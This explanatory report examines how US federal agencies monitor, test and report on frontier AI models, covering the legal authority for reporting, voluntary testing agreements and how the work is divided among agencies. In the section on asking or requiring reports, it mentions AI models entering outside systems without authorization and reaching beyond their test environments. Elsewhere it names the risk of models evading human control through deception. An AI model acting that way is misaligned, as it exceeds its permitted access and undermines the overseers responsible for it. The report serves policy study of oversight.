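# How US federal agencies are assigned to monitor and report on frontier AI capabilities

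## What the duties are and how they have changed since 2023

The United States has no single AI regulator, but since October 2023 presidents and Congress have told several federal agencies to find out what the most capable AI systems can do and report what they learn. Much of this work has gone to the Department of Commerce, through its standards laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense (the Trump administration calls the last the Department of War) have also had parts of it, as has the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking. President Biden set up a compulsory reporting scheme in 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since June 2026, Trump has run a voluntary arrangement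 under which developers may show the government their models before release.

### Why the government asks, and why it has to ask developers

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The government is interested in these models because of a few abilities that could do large-scale damage. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023; "the 2023 order"), gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

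According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the White House wants to use the weeks before a launch to find and fix the security weaknesses that a new model could exploit. The firm attributes this aim to Mythos, a model that Anthropic showed to a limited group in April 2026 and that could reportedly detect software vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers. The time before release matters even more when a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, because anyone can copy them and the copies can't be recalled.

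BIS gave broader, more industrial reasons when it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said arms makers and cybersecurity firms would build these models into their products, so officials needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and hard to sabotage. Officials also had to prepare for adversaries using similar models. BIS wrote that the government also needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so.

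Developers hold most of that information. Before release, a model runs only on computers that its developer controls, and only the developer has a full record of how it trained the model. Even after release, the public version can mislead a tester, because developers add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have complied. So developers often give the government's testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 5, 2026. By then, the Commerce Department's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, which it could not have tested without the companies' help. Agencies do not need that help to get models with published weights, which anyone can download.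 The center has assessed one such Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Terms of measurement

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large quantities. Officials use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A *compute threshold* is an amount above which a duty applies, such as the 10^26 operations in the 2023 order.

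The size of a *computing cluster*, a group of networked AI chips in one place, is its maximum number of operations per second, which is easy to confuse with a total number of operations. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach a total of 10^26. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

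An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, for instance in cyberattacks or biology. One kind is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare models. Another is *red-teaming*, in which testers act as adversaries and look for flaws and dangerous behavior.

"Frontier model" has no settled legal meaning. The 2023 order used the term *dual-use foundation model* for a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Trump's order of June 2026 uses *covered frontier model* for a model that meets a classified threshold of cyber capability, as determined by the NSA director. A model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking could therefore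 meet the 2023 definition and not the 2026 one.

### Orders, rules, statutes and agreements

An *executive order* is a written instruction from the President that executive branch agencies must follow. It can bind a company only where Congress has given the President that power, so Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. The next president can cancel an order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's.

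An *agency rule* has the force of law and stays in effect under a new president unless the new officials go through the work of repealing it. The agency needs a statute authorizing the rule and normally has to publish a draft and take comments first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only reached the draft stage. It announced its proposal on September 9, 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and took comments until October 11. The proposed rule was not binding, but the survey BIS had sent to developers that January was mandatory because BIS issued it directly under its 1950 act powers.

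A *statute* is an act of Congress, and only Congress can repeal it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None has become a statute, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

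Under a *voluntary agreement*, a company gives the government what it has agreed to give and can stop. The testing center relies on such agreements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 (the "2026 order"), also makes participation voluntary. It invites developers to provide access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and it expressly states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing.

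How voluntary this is in practice is debatable. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The administration's framework for vetting models might settle the point, but it is not public. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went over a draft with companies on August 4, 2026, and had no plans to publish it. Two days after the meeting, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that it had produced a new voluntary framework.

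### Three duties that are easy to confuse

People use "reporting" and "monitoring" for three different obligations, and a law can contain any one of them without the others.

Under the 2023 order, developers of potential dual-use foundation models had to tell Commerce about their training activities and plans, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total power. BIS proposed quarterly reports covering the quarter just ended and plans for the following six months. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models on their machines. The reporting clauses did not require any company to hand over a model.

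Some agencies have a duty to test or track AI capabilities themselves. Biden gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological, chemical or similar threats. The 2026 order gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the civilian cyber-defense agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which they must then maintain. An agency needs something to test, so in practice it depends on a company's reports, a voluntary agreement or published model weights.

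*An agency's duty to report to the President or Congress.* The 2023 order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate within 180 days how people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The Secretary then had to report to the President on which types of model posed such risks and how the government might oversee them.

An order can create one of these duties without the others. The section of the 2023 order that made companies report to Commerce did not require Commerce to tell the President what it had learned. The 2026 order provides for testing and for access to models, but does not require anyone to report the results to the President or Congress. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that, according to press accounts of its terms, creates none of the three duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'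 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord commits each company to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of its own board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted the next day that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it, though a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire their outside auditors.

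### One center, three names

Official papers use three names for the Commerce Department's testing center, which is part of NIST. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the change to June 3. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page records. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn.

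The second renaming changed little besides the name. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those in the Commerce Department's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign systems. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so anyone searching the government's records will need all three names and both abbreviations.

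### The main instruments by date

Two items in the table need a further source. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the center's first agreements to August 2024 and reports that the center has since renegotiated them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers the original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

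| Date | Instrument | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 30, 2023 | The 2023 order | Requires company reports on large models and clusters; assigns testing work to agencies |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS survey | Collects information from companies developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models |
| August 2024 | First testing agreements | Set up voluntary research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI |
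| September 11, 2024 | BIS proposed rule | Would turn the survey into quarterly reports |
| October 24, 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | Makes the AI Safety Institute the main contact for voluntary testing of companies' models |
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation | Cancels the 2023 order |
| June 3, 2025 | First renaming | Turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks |
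| December 18, 2025 | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Tells the Defense Department to form a steering committee on advanced AI |
| May 5, 2026 | New testing agreements | Add Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2, 2026 | The 2026 order | Sets up a classified cyber benchmark and voluntary access before release |
| August 2026 | Framework under the 2026 order | Sets unpublished terms for voluntary vetting |
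| September 29, 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and outside audits |
| Pending in December 2026 | FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act (draft) | Would create a regulator in Commerce with power to block dangerous models |

### The job in order

People who draft, carry out or audit a duty to monitor and report on frontier AI face the same decisions, and an early mistake tends to undermine later ones. For example, a well-designed report is of no use if the agency lacks the authority to request it.

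1. Find the legal authority to require the information, or settle for requesting it.
2. Choose the agency that will do the monitoring.
3. Set the trigger that brings a model or a company under the duty, whether by training compute, by capability or by the company's size.
4. Specify what companies report, and when.
5. Test the models, before release if possible.
6. Provide the staff, money, computing power and secure data handling that the work needs.
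7. Report the findings to the President, Congress and the public, and check that the agencies have done their part.

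## Finding legal authority to require or request reports

An agency can get information about an unreleased model in three ways. Congress can pass a statute requiring developers to report. The President can use a compulsory power that Congress previously granted for another purpose, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act. Or the agency can ask, and put in writing what the company agrees to provide. These options run from strongest to weakest in legal force, but the government has relied a lot on requests, which is how the Commerce Department's testing center gets access to unreleased models.

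### A new statute

A statute can specify which companies must report, which agency receives the reports, what officials may do with them and what happens to a company that refuses. A company challenging the requirement would have to argue that it is unconstitutional, which is much harder than arguing that Congress never authorized it. A later president could enforce the statute weakly but couldn't revoke it.

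Congress has not passed a law requiring companies to report on frontier AI. The three serious bills are still pending, and the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 provided for an AI steering committee in the Defense Department but did not require companies to report. A bill needs the President's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. On September 29, 2026, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The vice president said the same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

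### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act became law in September 1950, early in the Korean War. It originally gave the President seven sets of powers, including powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages. Congress let four of the seven expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining parts let the President put defense orders ahead of a factory's other orders, pay to expand production and, under section 705, demand information.

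Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The power applies to "any person", as far as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. In 2003 Congress specified that it includes collecting information for "industry studies" of how well American companies can meet the country's defense needs.

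Before officials use section 705, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that already shares its models with the testing center could therefore answer a demand by arguing that the government has the data it needs.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The court order and possible personal charges against executives put more pressure on companies than the fine, which is trivial compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending on data centers.

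Officials may not publish or disclose information that the President deems confidential, or for which a company requests confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to report. The rule should make companies more candid, but it also limits what an agency can share. Until Congress removed it in 1992, a paragraph in the section expressly let Congress and its committees see old price-control records. The current text does not mention sharing information with Congress or between agencies, and anyone drafting a new reporting duty should settle both points explicitly.

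### How the 2023 order used it

Section 4.2 of the White House's 2023 order cited the Defense Production Act and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The stated aim was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models had to report "on an ongoing basis". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its survey 88 days after the order. The order's clause on foreign customers of cloud companies relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

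The legal risk lay in the word "ongoing". The 2023 order and the quarterly schedule that BIS later proposed set no end point for reporting, whereas an ordinary BIS industrial survey ends after one set of questions. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Defense Department would survey about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in defense production.

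### Can a law for industrial surveys support continuous AI reporting?

Critics can argue that section 705 did not authorize the reporting clauses of section 4.2. A power to collect information for "administering" the act assumes that the government is doing something else under the act, such as placing priority orders, and the clauses involved no such action. They would therefore have to rest on the 2003 sentence on industry studies. But a study has a question and an end date, and it measures what American industry can supply for defense, whereas red-team results mostly concern how a product might harm the public. On this reading, Biden was using a survey power to supervise an industry, which Congress had never voted to allow.

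Two Supreme Court decisions support this side. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency may exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. There is also a political objection to interpreting the Defense Production Act broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes administrations of both parties using the act to subsidize favored industries "under an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Grabow objects to the subsidies, but a broad definition of national defense can also be used to justify reporting requirements.

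Other parts of the text support the defenders. Section 705 covers "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and a duty to keep records makes little sense unless it lasts for some time. Because the 2003 sentence describes what the power "includes", industry studies are an example of that power and not its limit. The act's definition of national defense also covers protecting critical infrastructure, which an AI system skilled at hacking would threaten.

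BIS's own reasoning also applies here. If arms makers and cybersecurity firms are going to build these models into their products, a model that is unreliable or easy to sabotage is a weakness in the industrial base, and testing is how to find it. A single survey of an industry moving this fast would also be out of date within months. The duty was only to provide information and did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, which makes it harder to describe as a power of vast significance.

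No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. The text clearly supports a one-time survey. It supports repeated questions about computing clusters and the security of model weights nearly as well, because the answers describe the industry's capacity and its weak points. A challenger would have the best chance against an indefinite requirement to report test results on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

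An agency trying again could lower the risk by tying each question to a specific defense need, setting an end date, and recording why no other agency has the data. Congress could lower it more by adding a sentence on AI to section 705, as it did for industry studies in 2003.

### Is section 705 still in force?

Section 705 is in force in early December 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. The Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that are exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not among them.

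The act lapsed in the autumn of 2025. Congress revived it that November, according to an earlier version of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The latest extension is one sentence in a stopgap spending bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

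| Period | Status of section 705 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force | 2018 reauthorization |
| October to November 2025 | Lapsed | None |
| November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force | Public Law 119-37 |
| January 30 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 |
| September 30 to December 11, 2026 | In force | Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 |

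It is unclear how a lapse in the Defense Production Act affects the government's power to demand information. During the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone told clients in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, though they could arguably still place rated orders under certain existing ones. Section 705 grants its power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which suggests that officials could keep demanding reports for two years after the act expires. But the expiry clause covers section 705 itself, so a company could argue that the two-year extension expires with the rest of the section. An agency would be unwise to base a reporting program on that phrase. A lapse doesn't excuse earlier violations, because the next section of the act preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over anything that happened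 before the expiry.

A possible fallback is section 4818 of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces, which grants a similar power to gather information, with the same two conditions and the same maximum prison term. It is not part of the Defense Production Act, so the December date doesn't affect it. But it is meant for administering particular chapters of defense law, and AI reporting would probably fit it even less well than it fits section 705.

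Congress may pass a longer extension. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the expiry date by five years and make other changes to the act. Until such a bill passes, anyone who plans to use section 705 should check the expiry date first.

### How the reporting duty ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also canceled many of Biden's other orders. Some papers mistakenly name Executive Order 14179, which Trump did not sign until January 23. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) also places the revocation among the first-day orders. Order 14179 directed officials to review the actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or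 rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

The BIS rule was still a proposal, so the new administration could leave it unfinished without repealing anything. A final rule would have taken longer to undo, although officials could have chosen not to enforce it in the meantime.

The duty behind the January 2024 survey ended less than a year later. Section 705 itself did not change, so a later president could order the reports again without going to Congress, as long as the act was in force. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 also outlasted the 2023 order.

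When Trump brought back a federal role in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was only now rebuilding what it had rushed to dismantle in 2025, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The new policy is narrower than the earlier one because it offers access to models but does not require companies to report. It also rests on an executive order, which the next president can revoke just as quickly.

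### Voluntary agreements as a legal form

Biden also began by asking companies for voluntary commitments. Fifteen leading AI companies made them in 2023, before the order, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). A testing agreement is more specific than these public pledges because one company and one agency sign a document about what each will do.

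In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. Under similar agreements from May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI share early versions of their models, and the center assesses the models' capabilities and security before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

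Section 705's secrecy rule protects only information that the government obtains under that section, so an agreement has to state who may see the model and the results, how long the agency keeps them, and whether it may pass them to other agencies. General federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, but it doesn't set those terms.

If a company refuses to sign, or signs and later stops cooperating, the agreement doesn't let the agency subpoena or fine it. The agency can only end its side of the arrangement or try to persuade the company. Officials have informal leverage because AI developers want government contracts and goodwill, and the President might use a power to compel them.

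The companies also have leverage. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Trump postponed similar guidance in May 2026, and that the version he signed in June cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It quotes Politico, which called this the industry's latest victory against heavier federal oversight.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

The accord that Trump signed with six AI companies contains no promise to report to a federal agency, at least as the press describes it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the same document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The company signatories are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia,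 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

By Mascellino's account, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. "Robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
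2. An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An "independent external auditor" or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Reports under the accord go no further than the company's own board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord acknowledges that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

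Trump suggested to reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also describes a planned ten-person board. Neither account describes that body as having a right to read the auditors' reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

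The accord could still be useful to a later regulator. If the companies honor it, each will have internal monitoring records and outside audits on file. A statute, or possibly a demand under section 705, could then require copies of those documents. Companies would find that less burdensome and harder to resist than an order to create new ones.

### Asking or requiring

Speed is the usual argument for requesting reports rather than requiring them, and it is a good argument against rulemaking but not against all mandatory reporting. An agreement needs only two willing parties, while BIS took more than ten months after the 2023 order to propose a rule and never finished it. However, BIS sent out its mandatory survey in under three months.

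Trust is a better argument for requesting reports, since companies that cooperate willingly may share more than an agency could compel. Nobody has tested whether the power to inspect "property" in section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers model weights, so an agency might not be able to force a company to hand over the model itself. Cooperating companies have lent testers versions with weaker safeguards, and their engineers can explain what the testers are seeing. A company that is subpoenaed has good reason to supply only what the subpoena lists. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is intended to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

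Many in the industry also fear that compulsory reporting will turn into licensing, although the 2023 order required reports without making anyone seek permission. A voluntary system can also drift toward licensing. If Hashim and colleagues are right that this has already happened, companies face an approval process with no published rule to rely on and no clear decision to challenge in court. Nolan reported in August 2026 that smaller labs were unhappy with the private framework.

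The main weakness of voluntary agreements is that they don't require developers who haven't signed one to give federal agencies any information about their models. The government also can't use its agreements to count these developers, and a count was one of the first things BIS wanted.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures count in favor of voluntary reporting because the companies made them despite the embarrassment, but they don't show how many similar incidents went unreported. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the recent hacking disclosures to Rugaber and colleagues as a reason not to put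 "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Compulsory reporting duties can end before voluntary agreements do, although compulsion is supposed to be more durable. In 2025, the president revoked the executive order behind the compulsory duty, ending it in a day, while the voluntary agreements continued. Unless Congress has enacted a duty, it lasts only as long as the administration wants it to. The company can also end a voluntary agreement, and is most likely to want to when a test threatens to delay an important release.

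The two approaches also collect different information. Officials need little goodwill to compel basic facts from every developer, such as who is training large models, where, and how they protect the weights. Testing an unreleased model in depth requires the developer's help, which the government has so far obtained only by agreement. A sensible design would require the basic facts by statute and keep the testing agreements, so that a company that withdrew from testing would still have to report.

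## Choosing which agency does the monitoring

Once the government has a legal basis for monitoring, it must decide who questions the companies and who tests the models. No agency has everything the job needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make companies answer questions but has no laboratory for testing models. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, can test models but can't make companies hand them over. The National Security Agency (NSA) has expert hackers and secret intelligence, but it also uses the products it would be assessing. Presidents have therefore divided the work among agencies, in a different way each time.

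### The candidates

| Agency | Power to demand information about models | Relevant skills | Secret work | Conflict of mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS (Commerce) | Yes, under section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Industrial surveys, chips, export controls | Some cleared staff | Decides what the same companies may export |
| CAISSI (in NIST, Commerce) | None; relies on agreements | Testing and measurement | Leads unclassified evaluations | Also promotes US industry's interests abroad |
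| NSA (Defense) | None | Hacking and code-breaking | Nearly all its work | Uses AI models and exploits software flaws to spy |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | None | Nuclear weapons, very large computers | Includes nuclear weapons data | Uses AI companies' products in its own research |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | None over models; its directives bind civilian federal agencies | Defending networks | Some cleared staff | Wants early access to models for defenders |
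| Treasury | None specific to AI | Weak points of the financial system | Has its own intelligence office | Also responsible for economic growth |
| Director of National Intelligence | None; coordinates the intelligence agencies | Intelligence on foreign AI programs | Nearly all its work | Now also leads White House AI policy |
| White House science office | None; advises the President | Science policy | Little | Promotes AI development |

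An agency can hire skilled people and get them security clearances, but it can't easily remove a conflict in its mission. CAISSI has one that is easy to miss. The center's tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. These tasks give foreign governments a reason to discount the center's assessments of Chinese models, and perhaps its reassurances about American ones, though they don't make its test results wrong.

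The NSA's conflict is more serious. Part of its job is to find software flaws and use them for spying, and a model that finds flaws quickly can help it do that. The agency already uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In May 2026, the NSA's parent department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In August, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the agency had taken a key role in the voluntary testing program. A developer that shows the NSA an unreleased model is therefore dealing with a tester, a possible customer and a spy agency at once. The 2026 order partly addresses this by making access subject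 to "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the model, but outsiders can't read the limits that officials chose.

The department is also in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the main developers. Breaking Defense described Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI as welcoming every American AI company except Anthropic, but with an exception for Anthropic's Mythos. An agency in that department might assess Anthropic's models fairly, but Anthropic would have grounds to doubt it.

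The Department of Energy has expertise that no other candidate agency can replace in judging whether a model has given useful advice on building a nuclear weapon. The person grading the model's answer has to know the right answer, which is secret. Cleared experts at the weapons laboratories can do that grading, but CAISI's staff mostly can't. The problem is milder for biological and chemical weapons because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, though some of the threat information is classified.

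Treasury is the least obvious candidate, but it looks after the security of the financial system, and banks would be early targets for anyone with an AI system that is good at hacking. Its prominence may also be partly due to its current secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight. If Bessent's interest is the main reason for Treasury's role, the role may shrink under the next secretary.

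### How four documents divided the work

Biden's 2023 order gave most of the work to the Commerce Department. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, a task the Secretary passed to BIS, and it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on red-team testing. Companies were to report their red-team results to Commerce, and once NIST had issued its guidance, those results had to come from tests based on it. BIS could therefore compel reports while leaving test design to NIST, which had no enforcement role. Both offices answered to the Secretary, who could settle disagreements between them. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security worked separately on weapons risks.

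CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that the 2023 order also required a memorandum on AI and national security. Biden issued it on October 24, 2024, as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. It divided testing by level of classification. The AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, became the companies' main contact and ran voluntary, mostly unclassified tests before and after release. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and was to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests.

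Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, when he signed its replacement, NSPM-11, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). NSM-25 had remained in force for more than 16 months after the order that required it ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also treats NSM-25 as replaced. *Speed Over Caution* describes the change as a move from caution to speed of adoption. It lists the recipients of the new memorandum's instructions with deadlines as the Secretary of War, the intelligence director, the NSA, the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management. Commerce and Energy are not on that list. An official who still cites NSM-25 as the basis for a testing program needs a newer basis.

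The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made Commerce's testing center, by then called CAISI, the lead evaluator of AI systems on both sides of the competition with China. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate American frontier models for national security risks, and that it examine adversaries' systems for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* finds that Commerce features in nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations. But the plan gave the center no new powers, and its recommendations don't bind agencies as an order would.

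Under its current mission, the center carries out much of the plan. Its staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples don't include models that evade human control, which concerned Biden, although the wording could cover them. The center is also to work with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, so some of the cooperation under NSM-25 could continue without the memorandum.

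Trump's order of June 2026 moved the lead from Commerce to Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), putting them in charge of both the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, but Commerce can only comment and has no veto. The NSA director must consult several officials before deciding which models count as covered, but Commerce isn't among them. The order doesn't name Energy, the intelligence director or BIS, though it allows coordination with "other agencies".

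The other jobs in the order help explain this lineup. Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA had to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These agencies are sensible leaders for a cyber-defense program but a poor choice for monitoring biological weapons risks, which the order assigns no one to test for.

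Commerce gained a slightly larger role between the draft and the signed order. According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was set to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR found two notable differences in the version signed on June 2. The review period was cut to 30 days (some industry officials had wanted 14), and the lead agencies are to consult the director of NIST through the Secretary of Commerce, the director's boss, instead of directly as in the draft.

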